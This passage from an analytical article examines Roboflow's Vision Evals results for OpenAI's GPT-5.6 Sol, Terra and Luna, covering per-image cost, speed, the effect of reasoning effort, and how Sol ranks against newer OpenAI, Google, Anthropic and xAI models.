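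All three models also became slower, which a price cut can't explain. The new OCR task probably contributed, since it requires structured records and boxes around text, and these longer answers take more time to generate. OpenAI's servers may also have been busier, which would lengthen the measured times because Roboflow counts the full wait for an answer.

These averages depend heavily on OCR and detection. Roboflow pools all the questions, so a task with more questions counts for more. If each task counted equally, Sol would average 9.0 seconds and 1.5 cents. Given the question counts estimated earlier for the other tasks, the published times for Sol, Terra and Luna all fit a detection test of about 250 pictures. OCR would then make up more than half of the average and detection nearly a quarter. With Sol, counting objects costs about 1 cent per image, while detection costs about 3.1 cents.

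Skalski wrote that the vision gains came with higher token usage across the GPT-5.6 family. In the November figures, GPT-5.5 cost 2.5 cents per image and took 10.1 seconds. Sol cost 2.7 cents at its launch prices, and GPT-5.5 still has that same price per token, so Sol's higher token use added only about 7% to the cost. With the promotion, Sol costs about a quarter less than GPT-5.5.

Even Luna's new price is high for continuous video. Roboflow's May post describes a factory line with three cameras, each taking 30 pictures a second, or about 7.8 million a day in total. Sending every picture to Luna at 0.11 cents each would cost about $8,600 a day, and sending them to Sol would cost about $148,000. Roboflow uses the example to recommend a small trained detector instead. The arithmetic supports that advice, although a factory could cut much of the cost by sending only a few pictures of each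 item.

### What high effort buys

Roboflow ran Sol on every task at both low and high reasoning effort:

| Task | Score, low → high | Cost per image, low → high | Seconds per image, low → high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection | 68.4 → 68.4 | 3.1 → 7.1 cents | 18.1 → 43.1 |
| Counting | 74.3 → 76.1 | 0.98 → 1.6 cents | 5.9 → 10.2 |
| Identification | 89.6 → 92.7 | 0.56 → 0.60 cents | 3.0 → 3.3 |
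| OCR | 63.6 → 65.3 | 1.9 → 4.8 cents | 12.7 → 29.1 |
| Reasoning | 66.0 → 71.7 | 0.86 → 1.2 cents | 5.3 → 8.2 |

Only the reasoning gain is larger than the variation between runs. On that task, Sol scored between 63.6% and 68.9% in its three low-effort runs and between 70.2% and 72.8% in its high-effort runs.

Sol's counting scores at high and low effort overlap. It got 55, 56 and 58 of the 74 questions right at high effort, and its best low-effort run got 56. High effort may improve counting slightly, but three runs at each level are too few to confirm it. The identification scores overlap too, though high effort adds so little to the cost there that a user might reasonably choose it anyway.

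At high effort, Sol's OCR score rose by 1.7 points, while its cost rose to two and a half times as much. Sol read about 106 of the 230 single values correctly, up from 100, but its text localization score fell slightly, from 52.2% to 51.6%. OCR was run only once at each effort level, so the gain can't be compared with the variation between runs.

The cost of each additional correct answer varies by task. On 100 reasoning questions, high effort adds about 34 cents and produces nearly six more correct answers, or about 6 cents each. On 100 counting questions, it adds 62 cents and produces fewer than two more correct answers, or about 34 cents each, if the gain is real. On 100 detection pictures, it adds $4 without changing the score.

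High effort adds far more tokens to Sol's output on detection than on reasoning. Judging from the costs, it raises output from about 160 to 350 tokens per reasoning question, and from about 1,150 to 3,150 per detection picture. The extra detection tokens don't make the boxes tighter. In Roboflow's results, mAP@75 was 46.1 at low effort and 45.1 at high effort, with overlapping runs.

OpenAI's *Model guidance* recommends high effort only when it measurably improves quality. By that standard, these results justify high effort for reasoning questions but not for detection. Developers who don't choose a setting get medium effort, which Roboflow doesn't test, so they may pay more than the low-effort figures suggest.

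Skalski didn't state the effort level in July, but the costs suggest it was low. High effort across all five tasks would average about 4.5 cents per image even at November's lower prices, compared with the 2.5 cents he reported.

High effort can also make a cheaper model competitive, though slower. On the reasoning task, Roboflow reports 65.6% for Luna at high effort, close to Sol's 66.0% at low effort. At these settings, Luna costs 0.15 cents per question, about a sixth as much as Sol, but takes 12.3 seconds instead of 5.3. This doesn't work for detection, where Luna reaches only 62.3 at high effort and takes 38.5 seconds per picture.

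In July, OpenAI introduced a Fast mode that runs Sol up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. If those ratios still apply, the average image would take as little as 5 seconds and cost 3.8 cents. Unlike a lower effort setting, Fast mode doesn't reduce the amount of reasoning.

### When more effort might help detection

Most of the benchmark's pictures are probably too small to test OpenAI's advice that more effort makes Sol more stable on large images, so Sol's flat detection score doesn't contradict that advice. Sol's detection costs imply about 2,000 input tokens per picture. If the written instruction takes about 150, the rest is enough for a picture of roughly 1,250 by 1,250 pixels, well below the size at which Sol becomes less stable.

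High effort may still prevent stray boxes on a full-size phone photograph while doing nothing for a smaller picture that Sol already handles normally.

Even then, high effort is an expensive remedy. A photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels needs 14,100 tokens at full size, which cost 5.6 cents before Sol writes anything. If Sol writes as much as it does on the benchmark's detection pictures, the totals would be roughly as follows:

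| Method | Image | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full size, high effort | 5.6 cents | 6.3 cents | 11.9 cents |
| Six crops, low effort | 5.7 cents | at least 2.3 cents | at least 8.0 cents |
| Shrunk to 1,600 × 1,200, low effort | 0.9 cents | 2.3 cents | 3.2 cents |

For 100,000 such photographs, shrinking them first would save about $8,700 compared with sending them at full size and high effort. Shrinking is the obvious choice when the objects are large. If it would make them too small to detect, cropping is probably worth trying before high effort, although neither company has published a test comparing how many objects the two methods find.

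## Sol compared with OpenAI's other models and with rivals

In his post for Roboflow, Skalski calls Sol the best vision model OpenAI has released, but he gives scores for only one earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5. Sol beats GPT-5.5 overall on Vision Evals. There is much less evidence about how it compares with OpenAI's older models, and by November several newer ones had overtaken it.

### OpenAI's models on Vision Evals

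The table compares Sol with other OpenAI models, using Roboflow's results of 10 November. All scores are at low effort, and the last column gives the unweighted mean of each model's scores. GPT-5.4 Mini is a smaller version of GPT-5.4, and the last two models listed came out after Sol.

| Model | Detection | Counting | Identification | OCR | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 15.8 | 58.6 | 83.3 | 51.1 | 57.0 | 53.2 |
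| GPT-5.5 | 43.6 | 68.0 | 89.6 | 58.4 | 70.6 | 66.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 61.0 | 67.1 | 83.3 | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 60.6 | 65.8 | 86.5 | 56.3 | 60.9 | 66.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.4 | 74.3 | 89.6 | 63.6 | 66.0 | 72.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.1 | 80.2 | 89.6 | 77.8 | 87.2 | 83.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 84.7 | 80.2 | 96.9 | 81.9 | 85.4 | 85.8 |

Sol leads GPT-5.5 by about six points on average, and detection accounts for five of them. Over the other four tasks, Sol's lead is 1.7 points, and it would be less than a point without the OCR questions that require boxes around text.

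GPT-5.5 is ahead of Sol on reasoning, which Skalski's post didn't cover. In Roboflow's comparison, GPT-5.5's worst low-effort run scored 69.5% and Sol's best scored 68.9%, so luck in a single run doesn't explain the gap. But the average difference is only about seven questions out of roughly 151, and a new set of pictures could reverse it.

Sol looks better against GPT-5.5 at high effort, where its five scores average 74.8, compared with 66.7 for GPT-5.5. It nearly catches up on reasoning, with 71.7% against 72.2%, and its lead outside detection grows to about four points. Someone willing to pay for high effort therefore has a stronger reason to prefer Sol than the leaderboard average suggests.

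Skalski also wrote that Terra and Luna made meaningful progress over GPT-5.5. On Vision Evals, Terra only ties GPT-5.5 overall, and Luna is slightly behind. Both score about 17 points higher on detection but lower on all four other tasks. The counting differences are too small to matter, but both trail by about ten points on reasoning. For questions that don't involve locating anything, GPT-5.5 is probably the best choice of the three.

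### The older models that Roboflow didn't run

Roboflow has never run GPT-5.4 on Vision Evals, so its *GPT-5.4 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) has no GPT-5.4 score to compare with Sol's. Roboflow has never run GPT-5.2 or GPT-5 on Vision Evals either, according to its *GPT-5.2 vs GPT-5.5* (2026) and *GPT-5 vs GPT-5.5* (2026).

Sol scored slightly lower than GPT-5.4 on the older benchmark of 67 pass-or-fail prompts. Roboflow (2026) lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.5 at 77.6% (52 prompts passed), and Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra at 76.1% (51 passed). Roboflow had this result a week before Skalski's post, which doesn't mention it.

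A one-prompt difference is too small to show that Sol is worse. Each model ran once, and the standard error of a score near 76% on 67 prompts is about 5 percentage points. Scores also vary a lot between runs. In June, Roboflow reported in *Claude Fable 5 for Vision* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed 50 prompts and Gemini 3.5 Flash passed 56. In the later results, both passed 53. Roboflow ran Fable 5 at maximum effort in June, so a change of setting might explain part of its rise, but it wouldn't explain Gemini's fall.

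The older benchmark is also poor at separating models that differ a great deal. GPT-5.4 Mini passed one more prompt than Sol on it but trails Sol by 19 points on Vision Evals. Roboflow's *GPT-5.4 Mini vs GPT-5.6 Sol* shows Sol ahead on all five tasks. Detection, which the older benchmark doesn't include as a category, accounts for over half of the 19-point gap, but Sol still leads by about 11 points on the other four tasks. The near-tie between Sol and the full GPT-5.4 on the older benchmark is therefore very weak evidence that the two models perform similarly.

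Still, Roboflow relied on this benchmark in June when it rejected Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 was the new state of the art for vision. Fable 5 had passed 50 prompts, which placed it tenth. A month later, Sol passed 51. Skalski's claim about Sol was narrower, since he ranked it only against OpenAI's other models, but on this benchmark he would have had to rank GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 level with it.

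Sol is very likely better than GPT-5.4 at detection. *FindIt* tested GPT-5.4 with the coordinate format that worked best for it and still found it well behind even Gemini 2.5 Flash at locating objects. GPT-5.5 was still weak at this in Roboflow's tests. GPT-5.4 could plausibly match Sol at reading and reasoning, as GPT-5.5 roughly does. Roboflow could easily check this, since it still offers GPT-5.4 in its Playground and through its hosted service.

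### GPT-5 a year earlier

OpenAI's models have been weak at locating objects since at least GPT-5, released in August 2025. *GPT-5 for Vision* (Gallagher, 2025) reported Roboflow's first tests of that model. The model got four of ten counting questions right and did poorly at detection on Roboflow100-VL, a collection of 100 unusual datasets assembled by Robicheaux and colleagues. Gallagher concluded that the model could understand a picture but could not accurately locate objects in it.

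GPT-5 nevertheless took first place on Vision Checkup, Roboflow's leaderboard at the time, which used more than 80 handwritten prompts about practical tasks. Roboflow's *Reflections on GPT-5 Vision Capabilities* reported that OpenAI's models held the top five places, but warned that GPT-5 could give different answers to identical prompts. *GPT-5's Vision Checkup*, a guest article by Roboflow on Latent Space, called GPT-5 a frontier model but not a new state of the art.

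GPT-5 ranked higher among its contemporaries than Sol did, at least on the kind of test Roboflow used in 2025. That doesn't make GPT-5 the better model, because its rivals were weaker too. OpenAI's models were already good at answering questions about pictures, and the comparison suggests that Sol mainly improved an ability that GPT-5 largely lacked.

### Sol against Google, Anthropic and xAI

Gemini 3.5 Flash led both detection and counting in the July test. As of 10 November, it still led Sol by more than four points overall and about six in counting. It also led by more than eight points on OCR. Gemini also serves as the benchmark's judge, but that can't explain its OCR lead, because Roboflow scores OCR with fixed rules. Sol compares best with Gemini on detection.

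Skalski was blunter in a public discussion of his post in August, writing that GPT-5.6 was much better at vision than earlier GPT models but still much weaker than Gemini 3.5 Flash and the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash. He also called the post somewhat outdated after about four weeks. As one approach, he suggested letting another model call Gemini as a tool whenever it needs to look at a picture. An agent could then use Sol to plan and write code and Gemini to process the images.

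He had concluded in his post that OpenAI was "much closer" to the leading VLMs than before. Both can be true, but someone who read only the title could easily miss that conclusion.

Other rivals are closer to Sol overall, with very different strengths:

| Model | Detection | Counting | Identification | OCR | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.4 | 71.6 | 100.0 | 72.6 | 72.2 | 76.8 |
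| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.4 | 74.3 | 89.6 | 63.6 | 66.0 | 72.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.4 | 63.5 | 100.0 | 72.3 | 66.2 | 71.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 54.4 | 70.3 | 90.6 | 68.0 | 71.5 | 70.9 |
| Grok 4.5 | 19.0 | 59.5 | 83.3 | 57.1 | 57.6 | 55.3 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released before Sol, has a higher average than Sol because it is better at reading, identification and reasoning. Sol is slightly better at detection and counting.

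Sol's 0.7-point lead over Claude Fable 5 depends on how much weight each task gets. Fable 5 would lead by about two points if detection were left out, and Sol's lead would grow to about three and a half if identification, which has only 32 pictures, were left out. Most of Fable 5's scores also come from single runs, so the two are best treated as tied overall.

Claude Fable 5 and Sol differ widely on individual tasks. In Roboflow's *Claude Fable 5 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), Fable 5 reads 70.9% of single values correctly and Sol reads 43.5%, a difference of 63 correct answers on an estimated 230 questions. Sol leads on text localization, with 52.2% to Fable 5's 31.6%. Of the two, Fable 5 is the better choice for copying serial numbers into a database, and Sol is better for locating labels on a circuit board.

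Claude Opus 5, also from Anthropic, has a similar profile. Roboflow's *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that it beat Sol on three of the five tasks, but Sol's 14-point lead in detection gives Sol the higher average.

Sol beats xAI's Grok 4.5 on every task, but Roboflow's *GPT-5.6 Sol vs Grok 4.5* (2026) reports Grok ahead on single values, with 47.8%. Grok's lead is only about ten correct answers from one run, which is weak evidence that it reads single values better. Still, Sol's abilities are uneven, since it beats Grok by 49 points in detection but does not clearly beat it on single values.

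### Where Sol stood in November

On 19 November, Roboflow ranked Sol 27th of 73 models. Its score of 72.4% hadn't changed since October, but its rank had fallen steadily as Roboflow added models:

| Results as of | Sol's rank | Models ranked |
|---|---|---|
| 13 October | 18th | 63 |
| 26 October | 19th | 65 |
| 10 November | 22nd | 68 |
| 19 November | 27th | 73 |

Sol fell nine places while the leaderboard gained ten models, so nearly all of the new models apparently scored higher than Sol. Four months after its release, its best task relative to other models was still detection, where it ranked 18th. Its lowest ranks were 31st in reasoning and 34th of 57 in OCR.

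OpenAI's own GPT-6 Astra overtook Sol in September. Roboflow's *GPT-5.6 Sol vs GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts Astra ahead on four of the five tasks. The largest gap is in reasoning, at 21 points or about 32 questions, which is too large for the choice of pictures to explain. In detection, Astra's worst low-effort run scored 81.0 and Sol's best scored 69.3. Astra also read 60.9% of single values correctly, an improvement in the area where Sol had improved least. Skalski's title was out of date within about two months, even if it was right when he wrote it.

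On the fifth task, identification, GPT-5.5, Sol and Astra tied at 89.6% at low effort, or 86 correct answers out of 96 across three runs. OpenAI's flagships did not measurably improve on these 32 pictures over two generations, while the best rivals got all of them right.

GPT-6.1 Terra then took first place in detection, with a score of 84.7 on 10 November. Its overall average of 85.8% is 13 points above Sol's, and it costs about a sixth as much per picture.

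Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the full leaderboard on 10 November with an average of 89.4%. It came first in counting, OCR and reasoning. It scored 90.1% in counting, getting about one question in ten wrong, while GPT-5.6 Sol gets one in four wrong. Nine days later, Roboflow listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol at an average of 90.3%. Models named Sol now differ by almost 18 points, so the version number matters when looking up Sol on the leaderboard.

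In Roboflow's 19 November results for the reasoning task, Google's Gemini 4 Neon ranked first with 92.9%, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra with 92.3% each. The three models' scores overlap between runs. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 66.0%, getting about 40 more questions wrong than any of the three.

Some much cheaper models had also caught up. Muse Ember averages 76.6% at about a twentieth of Sol's cost per picture and beats Sol on everything except detection. Qwen3.8 27B, the best model with publicly downloadable weights on the 10 November leaderboard, has no OCR score but averages 69.5% on the other four tasks, compared with Sol's 74.6%. Sol's lead in detection is less than three points.

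### OpenAI's own results and outside tests

OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-5.6 emphasised coding, professional work and computer use, and published relatively few vision scores. Its results for three tests support the view that Sol improved on GPT-5.5:

| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU Pro, without tools | 83.0% | 80.7% | 78.4% | 81.2% |
| gdp.pdf | 30.7% | 24.7% | 22.7% | 26.0% |
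| OSWorld 2.0 | 62.6% | 50.2% | 45.6% | 47.5% |

MMMU Pro consists of university-level questions about diagrams, charts and other images. Sol scores less than two points higher than GPT-5.5 on it, which fits Roboflow's finding that the two models are close on questions that don't require boxes. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 81.2% for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, so this is also one of the few published vision results in which Sol beats GPT-5.4, though only slightly.

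Sol's gain is larger in relative terms on gdp.pdf, a document test, but Sol still fails more than two thirds of the test. OpenAI reports 29.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 16.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is almost the opposite of Roboflow's OCR ranking, where both rivals lead Sol by about nine points. The tests probably measure different things, since a model can read a short serial number well and still handle a long document badly. OpenAI leaves Gemini 3.5 Flash, the strongest rival in Roboflow's July test, out of this table but includes it in several others in the same announcement.

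OpenAI reports that Terra and Luna both score below GPT-5.5 on MMMU Pro and gdp.pdf. It had no incentive to make its new models look worse than an old one, so these scores help support Roboflow's finding that the two cheaper models improved at detection and little else.

The 15-point gain on OSWorld 2.0 is the most relevant to Skalski's original reason for running his test. In this benchmark, a model completes tasks by operating desktop software. It has to find the right button before clicking it, so better localization should help. But localization can't be the whole explanation, because Luna locates objects far better than GPT-5.5 and still scores slightly lower on OSWorld. Planning and recovering from mistakes matter too. GPT-6 Astra has since reached 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0.

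OpenAI also reports a large gain on BenchCAD, a computer-aided design test. Without a Python tool, Sol scores 70.6% and GPT-5.5 scores 44.4%. With the tool, the scores rise to 83.4% and 55.8%, and the gap stays about the same. Design work depends heavily on shapes and positions, so the gain may reflect the same improvement that Roboflow measured with bounding boxes.

Independent tests of Sol, such as those on magazine pages and Braille, cover narrower skills and don't provide a broad ranking of OpenAI's models.
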